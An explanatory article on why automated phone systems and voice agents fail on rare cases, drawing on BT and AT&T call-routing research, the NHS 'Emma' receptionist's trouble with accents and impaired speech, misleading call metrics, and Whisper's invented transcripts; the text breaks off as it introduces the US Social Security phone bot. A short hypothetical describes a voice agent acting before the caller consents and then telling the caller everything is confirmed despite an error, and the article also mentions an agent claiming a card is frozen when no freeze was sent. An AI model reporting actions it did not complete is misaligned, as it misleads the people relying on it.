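# Automated phone systems and AI tools that fail on unusual cases: the long-tail reliability problem

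## How automated phone systems work and what the long tail is

An automated phone system answers calls to a company or public body without a human operator, and either handles the request or transfers the call to someone who can. These systems usually do well on everyday requests and badly on the long tail, meaning the many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a real share of all cases. The long-tail reliability problem is this gap in performance. It is easy to miss because the usual measures of quality count every case equally, so the results mostly reflect everyday cases. Medical software, chatbots and driverless cars have the same problem, but phone systems are a good place to start because engineers have been recording and counting real callers' requests since the 1990s.

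### Key-press menus

The first generation of phone automation is the phone menu, or IVR (interactive voice response). It plays a list of options, and the caller presses a key to choose one. Some menus also accept a few spoken words. *Building an Automatic Receptionist*, a 1998 paper by Edgington and Attwater from the British telephone company BT, lists the weaknesses of these menus. People forget which key goes with which service because the link is arbitrary. Designers keep each menu short to help callers remember the options, but then they need more layers of menus. Many callers also cannot tell which option covers their problem. *Vector-Based Natural Language Call Routing*, a 1999 paper by Chu-Carroll and Carpenter at Bell Labs, gives the example of a customer who may have to go through four or five nested menus to get the balance on a car loan.

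Edgington and Attwater studied 752 calls to BT's general operator line and sorted the callers by how they asked for help. Some named a service, such as directory enquiries, and some implied one. Others could only describe a problem, such as a phone that kept ringing because somebody was trying to send a fax to a household with no fax machine. A last group, "other", included confused callers and "the plain odd". Key-press menus suit callers who name a service and sometimes work for callers who imply one. The two engineers thought the menus "completely inappropriate" for everybody else.

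Spoken menus were of limited help. In a BT trial, most callers who wanted directory enquiries or a reverse-charge call said so when the menu offered those words, but far fewer callers with a fault on the line answered the prompt. Software that searched callers' opening sentences for telltale words also did worse on line faults. When it was set so that misses and false alarms were equally common, its error rate was about 2% for reverse-charge calls and about 25% for calls that ended in a line test. Nearly all callers who want to reverse the charges ask in the same words, while those with a bad line describe whatever has been happening to them.

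### "How may I help you?"

In second-generation systems, the caller answers an open question in ordinary speech, and the system assigns the call to one of a fixed set of types. AT&T named its research programme after the greeting, "How may I help you?". Gorin, Riccardi and Wright (1999), in *How May I Help You?*, wanted a machine that could handle callers' own words, so that callers would not have to learn the machine's. *Processing of Semantic Information in Fluently Spoken Language* (Gorin, 1996) describes a collection of more than 10,000 exchanges between customers and human operators, totalling about 200 hours. The callers used nearly 4,000 different words, but most wanted one of 15 services, such as an area code or a refund for a wrong number.

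The software learned which fragments of speech indicate which service. Of the callers who said "long distance", 55% wanted a refund; of those who said "made a long distance", 93% did. A request often holds several such fragments, so the system can get many words wrong and still route the call correctly. If it recognises "wrong telephone number" as "long telephone number", the words "I just made" still indicate a refund. *Natural Spoken Dialogue Systems For Telephony Applications*, an article by an AT&T researcher in Communications of the ACM, reports a correct classification rate of 97% for the experimental system, even with a word error rate of 32%.

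That redundancy exists only where many people have already phrased a request in similar ways. Gorin listed refund requests that his fragments missed. One caller said "I'm going to blame this one on my wife I misread her handwriting", and another kept getting "bells and things like that". After several rounds of additions, the fragments matched 64% of refund requests.

Some types of request were also more common than others. Gorin, Wright and colleagues measured this in *Semantic Information Processing of Spoken Language* (2000) using entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of calls of type i. Fifteen equally common types would have an entropy of 3.9 bits. AT&T's operator service had an entropy of 3.1 bits, the same as eight or nine equally common types (2^3.1 ≈ 8.6). A customer-care line for questions about bills and calling plans had 19 types and an entropy of 3.3 bits, equivalent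 to about ten equally common types.

The researchers labelled calls that fitted no type "other" and designed the system to send them to human agents. These calls made up 12% of requests to the operator service and 26% of those to the customer-care line.

For this to work, the software has to detect when a call is outside its list, and it can make two kinds of mistake. In a false rejection, it sends a caller with an ordinary request to an operator. Riccardi, Gorin and colleagues, in *A Spoken Language System for Automated Call Routing*, called that "a missed opportunity for automation". The opposite mistake sends the caller to the wrong place. Designers can make one mistake less common by moving a threshold, but the other then becomes more common. On the customer-care line, Gorin and colleagues got over 90% of classifications right at a false-rejection rate of 30%.

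Chu-Carroll and Carpenter dealt with rare requests more simply. Their bank had nearly 100 departments, but only 23 received more than ten of the roughly 4,500 recorded calls, so they built their router for those 23. Given perfect transcripts, the router sent 10.2% of calls to an operator and routed 93.8% of the rest correctly, a figure that excludes roughly three-quarters of the bank's departments.

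Live callers were harder to handle. In *OASIS Natural Language Call Steering Trial*, Durston, Farrell and colleagues (2001) connected 725 callers at a BT operator centre to an "automatic operator" over two days in October 2000. The software classified 53.9% of first requests correctly, and 9% of callers hung up during the opening exchange. But it asked callers to confirm whenever confidence was low, and only 0.7% of first requests led straight to the wrong service with no chance to object.

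### One call through a voice agent

The third generation is the voice agent, an AI system that holds a spoken conversation and can answer or act on a request without a fixed list of call types. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two designs. A cascade chains three models. The first turns speech into text, the second, a language model, decides what to say and do, and the third speaks the reply. A speech-to-speech system centres on a single model that takes in and produces sound, which can be quicker and can keep information in the voice that a transcript loses. Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), who work at the voice-AI company Smallest AI, say in *MTVA-Bench* that most voice agents are cascades.

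In one hypothetical call, several errors occur in sequence. A customer rings a courier company to move a delivery date, and the speech recogniser gets one digit of the tracking number wrong. The language model correctly chooses the rescheduling operation, but it submits the wrong number, and does so before the customer has agreed to the new date. The courier's database returns an error, but the agent tells the customer that everything is confirmed.

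The trouble in that call starts when the system converts speech to text. The agent first has to detect when the caller has finished speaking, and a pause in the middle of a long number can make it split one sentence into two or three messages. Noise also causes errors. In *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), a recogniser working on noisy recordings turned "Heat down" into "Feet down", and the model that received this text then chose the wrong object and action. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that errors in telecom and retail calls were mainly in names, order numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. Sometimes the system could not recover even after callers had spelled out their names as instructed. Context does little to help the system recognise these details, since they differ from one caller to the next.

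The system next works out the caller's intent from the text. In a cascade, the language model has only the transcript to go on. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) describes a case where the recogniser dropped "quinientos" (five hundred) from an amount, so the model read "dieciocho mil" (eighteen thousand) and repeated the wrong figure. To guard against such errors, the sample instructions for an agent in *EVA-Bench* (2026) warn that the transcript may contain misheard words and tell the agent to ask the caller to repeat anything that makes no sense. That could catch "Feet down", but not "dieciocho mil", because eighteen thousand is a plausible amount.

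Once the agent has settled on an intent, it answers or acts. Choosing the right action is the easier part. Mishra and colleagues ran seven language models through 490 simulated call scenarios, and six of the seven picked the correct operation at rates within 6.4 points of each other. But overall scores varied by 24.4 points, mostly because of wrong details, actions in the wrong order, broken rules and what the models told the caller. Meyer and colleagues point out that an agent can also say "your card is frozen" without having sent any instruction to freeze it.

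If the agent cannot finish a call, the remaining step is handover, which means passing the call to a person. An agent may hand over a call it could have completed, or keep one it cannot complete. AT&T's system labeled calls outside its list "other" and sent them to an operator. A language model can produce a fluent reply to almost anything, so it may answer a call that would once have gone to an operator.

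Contact centres use "containment" to mean the share of calls that end without a handover. *Staged Linguistic Seeding* (2026) describes a Korean-language system that has handled 74,298 live requests at two businesses, with containment of 85.8% at one and 90.6% at the other. The paper acknowledges that containment does not guarantee correct answers. A caller who gave up may also count as contained.

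A failure of that sort is a silent failure, which the system and its operator's figures record as a success or do not record at all. The card that nobody froze is another example. Older systems also had silent failures. Speech Technology's *Lessons Learned from Deploying Natural Language Call Routing* warned that companies often measure misrouting from the records of each pool of agents, which leave out trouble callers have before they reach an agent. In the BT trial, 7% of the callers whom the system asked to confirm a wrong service ended up in the wrong place, mostly because they said "yes" without listening to the prompt or understanding it. Silent failures probably last longest among rare requests, because no single kind of complaint arrives often enough for anyone to see a pattern.

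### The long tail in numbers

Common cases are the kinds a system meets often, and unusual cases are the kinds it meets seldom or never. Each kind of unusual case seems too rare to deserve much attention, but together they add up to a large number. For example, Riccardi and colleagues found that only 1.6% of the words callers spoke were missing from the system's dictionary, but 30% of requests contained at least one of them. With an average of 19 words per request, about 26% of requests would contain a missing word by chance alone (1 − 0.984^19).

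New words also keep appearing. After 752 calls, Edgington and Attwater were still finding about 0.8 new words per call. They fitted a power curve, v = A·c^m, in which v counts the different words heard in the first c calls and A and m are constants. It predicted that after 10,000 calls a new word would still appear about every four calls. Requests may well follow the same pattern, and statisticians have methods for estimating the share that nobody has seen yet.

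Even a rare type of request can come in often if a system takes enough calls. AT&T sold its technology as VoiceTone, and the first client, Medco, took nearly two million calls a week, according to TMCnet. At that volume, a request that makes up one call in 10,000 would come in about 200 times a week.

A hypothetical system receives 1,000,000 calls. Of these, 90% are common, and the system handles 98% of them correctly. The other 10% are unusual, and it handles 40% of them correctly.

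| | Calls | Handled correctly | Failures | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 900,000 | 882,000 | 18,000 | 23% |
| Unusual | 100,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 77% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 922,000 | 78,000 | 100% |

An unusual call is thirty times as likely to fail as a common one, and unusual calls produce more than three-quarters of the failures even though they are only a tenth of the traffic. Yet average accuracy, the share of all cases handled correctly, is 92.2%, a number few managers would worry about.

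The table treats all failures as equally bad. If a failed unusual call instead does ten times the harm of a failed common one, the common failures add up to 18,000 units of harm and the unusual ones to 600,000, or 97% of the total. The factor of ten is an assumption, and the result depends on it. At a factor of three, the unusual calls' share is still 91%. Some unusual calls matter very little, such as one in BT's recordings from a caller who claimed to be Satan. If failures on unusual calls did only a tenth of the harm of common ones, their share would drop to 25%.

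### Where unusual cases come from

A call can be unusual because of how the caller speaks. Someone with a speech impairment or an accent the recogniser rarely processes may fail at the first step, even with a routine request. Durston and colleagues named regional accents and fast speech among the possible reasons for their high word error rates.

In other calls the request is unusual. One BT caller asked how to spell the name of a place in Cornwall. Sometimes the person and the request are ordinary but the circumstances are unusual. Mishra and colleagues include a test call in which a dairy cooperative rings a farmer for her estimate of the evening's milk. The answer is zero, because a cow has mastitis and a veterinary worker has told the farmer to throw the day's milk away. The agent has to record the zero under the right reason and not press her to supply milk anyway.

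One call can combine several of these sources. The longest opening request in BT's recordings, at 163 words, came from a caller who had already rung about five times. The caller was trying to reach an Italian tax office on a number that, according to a recorded message, did not exist. Distinguishing the sources is still useful because they need different fixes. Recordings of more varied voices will help a caller with a rare accent, but not one whose request has no written procedure.

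In the invented system, 2% of common calls also fail, perhaps because of a click on the line. Such errors are random in the sense that the same caller will probably succeed by asking again. An unusual case, however, tends to fail again on the second and third attempts because whatever caused the failure is still there.

Deliberate attacks differ from unusual but honest calls because an attacker looks for a weak spot and can return to it at will. The mix of ordinary calls therefore doesn't show how often attacks will happen. Meyer and colleagues, whose company Veris AI runs the simulation platform they used, report that bank-card agents completed the task on 63.1% of 3,300 simulated calls. This figure does not measure accuracy on honest but unusual callers, because 32 of the 100 scenarios put the agent under adversarial pressure, for instance from a caller who pushes it to replace a lost card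 without freezing it first.

### Why tuning for the average neglects rare cases

Engineers usually train a system to reduce its error over a whole collection of examples, so each kind of case counts in proportion to how often it appears. Riccardi and colleagues documented a small instance of what follows. They wanted their recogniser to treat some word sequences as single units, and they kept a sequence only if it lowered perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model has to choose between at each point, averaged over the training text. They compared two ways of ranking candidate pairs of words x and y:

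- mutual information, log [P(x,y) / (P(x)·P(y))]
- a correlation coefficient, P(x,y) / (P(x) + P(y))

If two words only ever occur together, with probability p, their correlation coefficient is 0.5 however rare the pair is, but their mutual information is −log p, which is largest for the rarest pairs. Ranking by mutual information therefore puts rare pairs at the top. After the researchers evaluated 1,000 candidates and kept 300, perplexity fell by 20% with the correlation coefficient and by 4% with mutual information. Rare pairs have little effect on an average, so a procedure that keeps whatever improves the average leaves them out.

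Scarcity of examples has the same effect. Durston and colleagues excluded every word that appeared only once in the training calls, which cut their vocabulary from about 4,500 words to about 2,500. This was reasonable, since a statistical model learns very little from one example.

*Natural Spoken Dialogue Systems For Telephony Applications* recommends choosing tasks that do not need perfect accuracy, and suggests that a system that understands callers 85% of the time will probably automate more calls than a complicated keypad menu. This is a sound argument for accepting some failures, as long as callers the system misunderstands reach a person or come to little harm if they do not.

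Average accuracy doesn't show when that condition fails. Suppose a change to the invented system raises accuracy on common calls from 98% to 99.2% but lowers it on unusual calls from 40% to 30%. Separate figures for each subgroup of callers would show the loss, but the average rises from 92.2% to 92.28%, so a team that tracks only the average will adopt the change. Failures among unusual calls rise from 60,000 to 70,000. If each does ten times the harm of a common failure, total harm rises by 14%.

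## An AI receptionist in South Yorkshire and the callers it could not understand

Emma is a voice agent made by QuantumLoopAI that answers the phone at GP surgeries, the family-doctor practices of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). It covers about one million patients, according to NDTV. In 2026, patients in South Yorkshire complained that Emma could not understand them. The Rotherham and Doncaster branches of Healthwatch, the watchdog that collects patients' experiences of health and social care in England, took up the complaints.

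Judith Butterfield, 71, told the BBC about her calls. A stroke had left her speech fragmented and affected the right side of her body, including one hand. Digital Trends reports that Emma, the AI receptionist, could not make out her name and told her to turn off speakerphone, which she relied on because of her hand. The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea* reports that she registered with another surgery after several attempts to book an appointment, and that her old surgery has since withdrawn the system.

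Butterfield's request was one of the commonest a surgery gets. Only her voice was unusual, and that was enough to defeat the system.

### Why surgeries bought Emma

Most surgeries that bought Emma could not keep up with their phones. Healthwatch Doncaster's *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026) starts with a surgery whose patients complained in every survey that they could not get through. Another was losing receptionists faster than it could replace them. Conisbrough Group Practice in Doncaster turned to Emma after a receptionist left. On a typical Monday, four of its six staff did nothing but answer calls, according to Antena 3's *Peste un milion de pacienți ai medicilor de familie din UK*.

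Gordon House, a surgery in West London, was under similar pressure. In *Dear AI EMMA -You're fired!*, Rory Cellan-Jones, a patient there, describes visiting the surgery, which took 350 to 400 calls a day. About 25 people rang at exactly 8 a.m., and each call lasted around five minutes. The surgery had lost five of the six receptionists it had recruited since the previous July, and a new one needed six to eight weeks of training.

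Saving money seems to have mattered less. *AI-powered reception* (2025), a conference listing for Emma, advertised a cut of up to 80% in the cost of handling calls. But one practice manager told Healthwatch Doncaster that she could employ a full-time member of staff for what the system cost, and another surgery told its patients in writing that Emma cost more than a receptionist. Neither had cut a reception post. The listing and the surgeries could both be right if staff spend fewer hours on the phone and do other work instead.

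### What happens on a call

Emma answers within three rings, however many people are calling at once. It asks why the patient is ringing, and the patient answers in their own words. It then asks more questions, usually including the patient's name, date of birth and address, and sends the surgery a written request. A member of staff reads the request and decides what to do next, and a GP makes any medical decision.

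Patients may expect more than Emma offered at Gordon House, where it asked the same questions as the surgery's online form and did not follow up on the answers. When a patient said "I want medication", the request did not name the drug, so a receptionist had to ring back and ask which one. The transcripts also had mistakes, such as "Pizza" for a patient called Peter. Patients at another surgery, in North Lincolnshire, reported errors in their dates of birth, according to Digital Watch's *AI receptionist begins work at UK GP surgery*.

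Staff work from the written request, so a mistake in it can cause problems after the call ends. A wrong date of birth could match the request to no patient or to the wrong one, and a receptionist who reads only the text cannot tell that the patient said something different.

### The company's reply

QuantumLoopAI answered the complaints in a statement that Tech Times UK's *NHS AI Receptionist Can't Understand Yorkshire Accents* (2026) quotes. A spokesperson said that the company had designed and trained Emma to understand a wide range of accents and dialects, and that Emma supports 17 languages besides English. The company's profile in a government catalogue of suppliers, under the name QuantumLoop Technologies, gives 11. The spokesperson said that Emma transfers a call to reception when it cannot understand a request, and that any caller can ask for a person at any time. The company also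 said that more than 90% of callers had noticed an improvement in the service.

Callers who want a person have to ask for one out loud, and a system that cannot make out a patient's name may not make out "receptionist" either. Transferring callers when the system fails to understand them is better protection, but it depends on the software detecting that it has failed. If Emma accepted "Pizza" as Peter's name, the error would not have triggered a transfer.

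The 90% figure is believable as a statement about most patients, because anyone who used to wait half an hour in a queue will probably notice that it has gone. But the figure was reported without the sample size, the wording of the question or any description of who answered it. If the company asked only people who completed a call, the figure leaves out those who hung up. Suppose 950 of 1,000 callers complete their calls and 91% of those report an improvement. The survey result is 91%, but only about 86% of all callers are known to be better off.

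Even a survey that reached everyone could hide the problems of a small group. The British stammering charity Stamma polled over 6,000 UK adults in 2023 and found that 1.8% say they stammer, which it calculates is an average of 75 adult patients per surgery. If Emma failed every one of them, more than 90% of patients could still report an improvement, so the claim and the complaints can both be true.

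### What Healthwatch Doncaster found

Healthwatch Doncaster spent six months speaking to surgeries, practice managers, reception staff and patients across South Yorkshire, and also used complaints that people had sent in. It acknowledged that people tend to get in touch when something has gone wrong, so it reported only problems that more than one person had raised at more than one surgery. This is good evidence that the problems exist and are not confined to one place, but it cannot show what share of calls fail. Complaints overstate how often the system fails and the company's satisfaction figure probably understates it, and neither measures how many callers each surgery's system misunderstood.

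The surgeries reached different conclusions about their systems. The one whose patients could never get through still uses its system and says it is going well. A surgery in Barnsley has used one for longer than any other Healthwatch found. Staff morale there "went through the floor" at first and the local accent caused real trouble, but after six months the practice manager said she would do it again. A surgery in Sheffield tried a system and switched it off.

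The surgery that had been losing receptionists also gave up on Emma, after patients who could not use it began coming to the building before it opened at eight and taking the same-day appointments. Patients who had rung and answered all of Emma's questions reached the front of the queue to find nothing left, and accused the others of queue jumping. Aggression towards the receptionists rose sharply. The surgery then ended same-day bookings in person, which closed the one route that had worked for people who could not manage the phone. The problem was milder at Gordon House, where patients learned that they could force a transfer by refusing to talk to Emma, and the phone queues built up again.

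Other patients much prefer the new arrangement. Many, especially younger ones, told Healthwatch they liked not having to queue or explain themselves to a receptionist. The preference is not limited to younger patients. Joan Downing, a 70-year-old patient at Conisbrough who cares for her brother, had sometimes hung up on the old phone line because the wait was so long. When her brother's legs swelled badly, she rang Emma, and his GP sent a paramedic in less than an hour.

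### The burden of spelling

The most common complaint to Healthwatch Doncaster was that Emma could not understand the Yorkshire accent. One patient rang four times, and Emma did not understand her answers on any of the calls. At one surgery the system could not handle a patient's postcode. Kym Gleeson, who manages Healthwatch Rotherham, pointed out that accents vary widely even within South Yorkshire, so a speech recogniser that copes with one may struggle with another from the next town. She also said that Emma had sped up call handling overall.

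When Emma cannot make out a word, it asks the caller to spell it, sometimes in the phonetic alphabet ("alpha, bravo, charlie"). Healthwatch accepted that this has a safety reason. A misheard medicine name could lead to a patient getting the wrong drug, and "M for Mike" is much harder to confuse with "N" than "M" alone. But most people cannot spell their own medication, and very few know the phonetic alphabet. Callers with strong local accents and callers whose names are uncommon in English are the most likely to be asked to spell words out.

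Spelling out a name is also hard for people who have difficulty speaking. A caller who stammers on a name now has to say each letter separately, and someone who has lost words after a stroke may not be able to spell it at all. The procedure makes the written record safer for callers who can complete it, but the others are more likely to give up.

### The bypass list and other settings

Surgeries could already avoid this problem by keeping a list of phone numbers that always ring through to a person. Staff call it the bypass list, the vulnerable patients list or the VIP list, and practice managers told Healthwatch Doncaster that it was among their most valuable tools. A surgery that knew about Butterfield's speech could have added her number. Since 2016, the NHS Accessible Information Standard has required surgeries to identify, record and meet patients' communication needs.

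Hardly any patients know about the list that exempts people from the digital system. Healthwatch dealt with complaints that arose because nobody had told vulnerable patients or their relatives that the patients were already on it. At some surgeries, patients who could not cope with the system could ask to join the list only by email or online form.

The list also covers only people whose difficulties a surgery can foresee. One woman rang because the surgery's app had offered her an appointment a week away and she needed to be seen that day. She was in serious pain, the system kept repeating itself, and she ended the call in tears. Her voice may have been easy to recognise on any other day, and if so, nobody would have thought to add her number to the list.

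Other settings matter more for callers like her. Surgeries control how many times a caller has to ask before Emma transfers the call, and which phrases trigger a transfer at once. They also decide what happens to a patient who has no smartphone and cannot open a link. Suppliers told Healthwatch that such a patient would not reach a person by default, but that surgeries could change this. Most surgeries had never thought to check how their own system handled these patients.

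Language support was another neglected feature. In principle, patients can speak to these systems in their own language and the surgery receives the request in English. Healthwatch Doncaster considered this the biggest opportunity it had found, but at one surgery nobody knew whether anyone had ever used it. In the neighbouring town, Healthwatch Rotherham's *August 2026* (2026) lists difficulties with AI phone systems among the concerns of people who do not speak English.

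Healthwatch Doncaster concluded that results depended heavily on how surgeries set up and ran the system, and that the technology was not the main issue. The surgeries that did well had somebody who read the output, reported mistakes and checked the corrections, which is realistically a full-time job. This explains a good deal, but the study could not separate the effect of a surgery's effort from that of its mix of patients. Healthwatch warned that a surgery with mostly older patients would get a different result from one where many speak little English. Changing the settings can also get a caller to a person sooner, but it does not help the software recognise a Barnsley accent.

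### How a failed call counted as answered

The woman in pain told Emma her symptoms, Emma told her to go to an emergency department, and she hung up. Healthwatch Doncaster found that her call was recorded as answered in the figures the surgery receives.

QuantumLoop Technologies' *EMMA AI*, the product's entry in the government catalogue, advertises that Emma "Answers 100% of calls instantly". A system that can pick up any number of calls at once will score close to 100% on this measure, whatever happens after the greeting. The measure made sense when patients' main problem was an engaged line or a long queue, because a patient who got through had reached a receptionist. A patient who gets through to Emma may not be understood, and the figure doesn't measure that.

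Official guidance can have the same gap. NHS North East London (2026) said each practice must carry out its own clinical safety checks on a virtual receptionist, and advised practices to seek assurances about service standards, such as 99.9% availability during surgery hours. QuantumLoop Technologies guarantees 99.9% availability, but Emma could meet that standard and still fail Butterfield on every call.

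The company's dashboard offers some figures that could help, including abandoned calls and how often the same people ring back. A patient calling four times in a morning is a strong sign of trouble. But a count of abandoned calls is useful only if it includes people who hang up on Emma mid-conversation, as well as those who hang up before anybody answers. Somebody also has to check the figures. In its guide for surgeries, Healthwatch asks them to count the people who gave up, "which almost nobody currently does".

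Those people disappear from the figures in several ways. *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor* (Landymore, 2026) quotes one patient from Healthwatch Rotherham's evidence who hung up and did not bother to book. In the records, that patient may look the same as someone who no longer needed a doctor. Others walked to the surgery, which added to the work at the front desk while the phone statistics improved. Patients who changed surgery, like Butterfield, dropped out of their old surgery's surveys, and a surgery's average satisfaction rises when it loses the patients it serves worst.

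### Word error rate

To find out how much worse a recogniser does on some voices, researchers compare its output with a correct transcript of the same recording. The usual measure is word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the recogniser replaced with other words, D is the number it left out, I is the number it added, and N is the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose a patient says "I need my blood pressure tablets" and the recogniser produces "I need blood pleasure tablets today". It has left out "my", replaced "pressure" and added "today". Three errors in a six-word sentence give a word error rate of 50%. The rate can exceed 100% because a recogniser can add any number of words. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (2025), a study of recognisers on Dutch speech from older adults, found 50 outputs with rates of 200% or more.

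Word error rate counts every mistake equally. Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, give the example of a recogniser that gets the same penalty for writing "medication" instead of "medicine" as for writing "medication" instead of "celebration". A single error can matter even more on a surgery's phone line. The transcript "My name is Pizza" has only one wrong word in four, but it is useless for finding the patient's record.

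Even the correct transcript can be a matter of choice. *What Counts as an Error?* (2026) describes a two-second recording of a person who stammers. One recogniser wrote "and I got it" and another "and i got i i got it". If the reference is the four-word sentence the speaker intended, the second output has three extra words, an error rate of 75%. If the speaker said all seven words of the longer version and the reference includes them, the first output is missing three, an error rate of 43%. A surgery wants the intended sentence, while a speech therapist may need the repetitions. The researchers tested 11 recognisers against both kinds of reference, and their review of recent conference papers found only one earlier work that had done the same.

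### Why recognition does worse on some voices

Speech recognisers learn from recordings, and they have far fewer recordings of some kinds of speech. OpenAI trained its transcription model, Whisper, on 680,000 hours of audio. Alsayegh and Masood put the prevalence of dysarthria, a disorder in the muscular control of speech, at 170 people per 100,000. If people with dysarthria had contributed a proportionate share of Whisper's audio, they would account for about 1,160 hours, split between many languages and several forms of the condition. Their true share is probably smaller, since people who find speaking difficult seldom narrate videos. A developer can adapt a recogniser to one speaker, but only with recordings of that speaker, and Emma has none when a patient first rings.

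Phone lines also remove some of the sound that helps distinguish words. A traditional line carries frequencies from roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz, and much of the sound that separates "s" from "f" is above that range. Speakerphones add echo and room noise, which may be why Emma asked Butterfield to switch hers off.

Software that treats silence as the end of an answer will also cut off callers who pause partway through. Someone with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, may stop for several seconds to find a word, or may make a false start, such as "sch-" before "school". *STEAMROLLER* (2026) lists five forms of stammering: blocks, drawn-out sounds, repeated sounds, repeated words or phrases, and interjections. In a block, the speaker is trying to talk but no sound comes out.

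The recogniser also favours likely words. In the classic design, it chooses the word sequence W that gives the highest value of P(audio | W) × P(W). The first term measures how well the words fit the sound, and the second measures how common they are. Many newer recognisers handle both in one network, but they learn a similar bias from their training data.

Suppose a caller's surname is Okoro, and O'Connor is 100 times as common in the training data. If the recogniser handles the caller's speech well, the sound might fit Okoro 1,000 times better than O'Connor, which makes Okoro the more likely result by ten to one. If the accent is unfamiliar or the line is poor, the sound might fit Okoro only ten times better, and the recogniser would then favour O'Connor by ten to one. The recogniser relies more on how common a name is when the sound is unclear, so a rare name and an unfamiliar voice cause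 more errors together than either does alone. This would also explain why the callers Emma asks to spell their names tend to have strong accents or uncommon names.

### How large the gaps are

The best-known early measurement is *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020), which found that recognisers from large American technology companies made considerably more errors on the speech of Black Americans than on that of white Americans. The study is good evidence that such a gap can go unnoticed in a widely used product, but the companies have since replaced those systems, so it may not reflect the gap's present size.

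The evidence that Emma has trouble with Yorkshire accents is still mostly testimony. Patients and practice managers at several surgeries described the same difficulty, which makes it hard to dismiss. But no one can tell from a complaint alone whether the problem came from the caller's accent, a bad line or a question the caller did not expect. QuantumLoopAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing Emma's error rates for different groups of callers.

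There are better measurements for dysarthria, a speech disorder. Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial services on 732 recorded utterances from eight people with cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerves that control movement. Four services were conventional recognisers, and four were language models from OpenAI and Google that accept audio. Current recognisers have word error rates below 5% on typical speech. The best services had rates of about 1 to 2% for speakers with mild dysarthria, so a speech disorder does not by itself rule out good recognition. For speakers with severe dysarthria, every service had a rate above 51%.

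On severe dysarthria, the language models did no better than the conventional recognisers, even though they might have been expected to guess unclear words from context. OpenAI's GPT-4o had an error rate of 60.1%, partly because it sometimes stopped writing in English. Instructing it to transcribe word for word lowered the rate to 52.9%. There were only two speakers with mild dysarthria and four with severe dysarthria, and newer models may do better. On the other hand, the speakers wore headset microphones, which give a much cleaner signal than a phone.

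An average word error rate would barely reflect a much higher rate among a small group of callers. If 99% of callers had a word error rate of 5% and the other 1% had a rate of 51%, the overall rate would be about 5.5%.

Studies of stammering show a similar pattern, but their results are harder to sum up in one number. *On the Difficulty of Token-Level Modeling of Dysfluency and Fluency Shaping Artifacts* (2025) contrasts word accuracy of up to 95% on fluent speech with high error rates on stammered speech. The error rate depends on the severity of the stammer and, as the two-second recording showed, on whether the researchers count the repetitions.

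Some of the evidence on aphasia comes from artificial voices. *AphaVoice* (2026) describes a speech generator that imitates patients with aphasia, and breaks down a speech recogniser's errors on its output. Omitted words made up 43 to 49% of the errors and replaced words 31 to 35%, as when "departs" became "depots". Added words made up about a fifth. Their absolute rate was 5.8 to 7.8%, which implies an overall word error rate of roughly 30 to 40%. Some of the omissions were only "uh" and "um", so the rate somewhat overstates the loss of meaning. Simulated patients are no substitute for real ones, but the pattern of errors is a useful guide to what a recogniser loses.

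### Sentences that nobody spoke

More troubling, Whisper sometimes writes fluent sentences with no basis in the recording. Koenecke and colleagues documented this in *Careless Whisper* (2024). According to *Calm-Whisper* (2025), they found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the transcriptions they checked, and 38% of the inventions were harmful, for instance because they introduced violence or false associations. Inventions were more common for speakers with aphasia, especially in recordings with long silences.

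If a surgery took 400 calls a day, each producing one transcript, and the same rates applied, about four requests a day (one per cent) would contain invented text, and one or two of those would be harmful. It is unknown whether these rates would apply to Emma. There is no evidence that it runs on Whisper, and the complaints about Emma concern misheard words rather than invented text.

These inventions are an extreme result of Whisper's bias toward likely text. Whisper writes its transcript one piece at a time, basing each piece on both the audio and the text so far. When the audio contains no words, the earlier text and patterns learned from the training data determine what it writes. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found invented sentences in four of 16 transcribed conversations. In one, a woman was describing her mother's death, and Whisper added a line about "my wife, whom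 I loved so much". Another transcript ended with a subtitler's credit, presumably learned from the video captions in Whisper's training data.

Later studies tested the fault directly by giving Whisper recordings with no speech in them, so any text it produced was invented. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) used noises and natural sounds, and listed the most common phrases so that software could filter them out. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of the recordings, often repeated acknowledgements or phrases typical of subtitles. That rate is a poor guide to ordinary conversation, but a patient who pauses for a long time to find a word also creates a short recording without speech.

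Developers have reduced the problem. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) presents a version of Whisper modified to record exactly when each word occurs. On the aphasia recordings that Koenecke and colleagues had flagged, it invented nothing harmful, though it got stuck repeating itself on ten of them. The developers dealt with the repetitions by deleting any word that supposedly lasted less than 50 milliseconds, which is too short for real speech. Researchers were still proposing new remedies for Whisper in September 2026, and a surgery usually has no way of knowing which model and version its supplier uses, or what filters the supplier has added.

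An invented sentence in a transcript is harder to catch than a misheard one. Any receptionist would notice "Pizza" in the name field, but a fluent, invented sentence about a symptom looks normal. The only sure way to check is to listen to the call. QuantumLoop Technologies keeps recordings for 30 days by default but may keep transcripts for up to eight years, so a transcript can remain on file long after the recording needed to check it is gone.

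## The US Social Security phone bot and the questions it had no answer for

Emma records patients' requests for the surgery's staff to answer, but the phone bot of the US Social Security Administration (SSA) answers callers itself with stored replies to 74 frequently asked questions. The agency pays retirement, survivors' and disability benefits under complicated rules, so a caller can speak clearly on a good line and still ask something that none of the replies covers.

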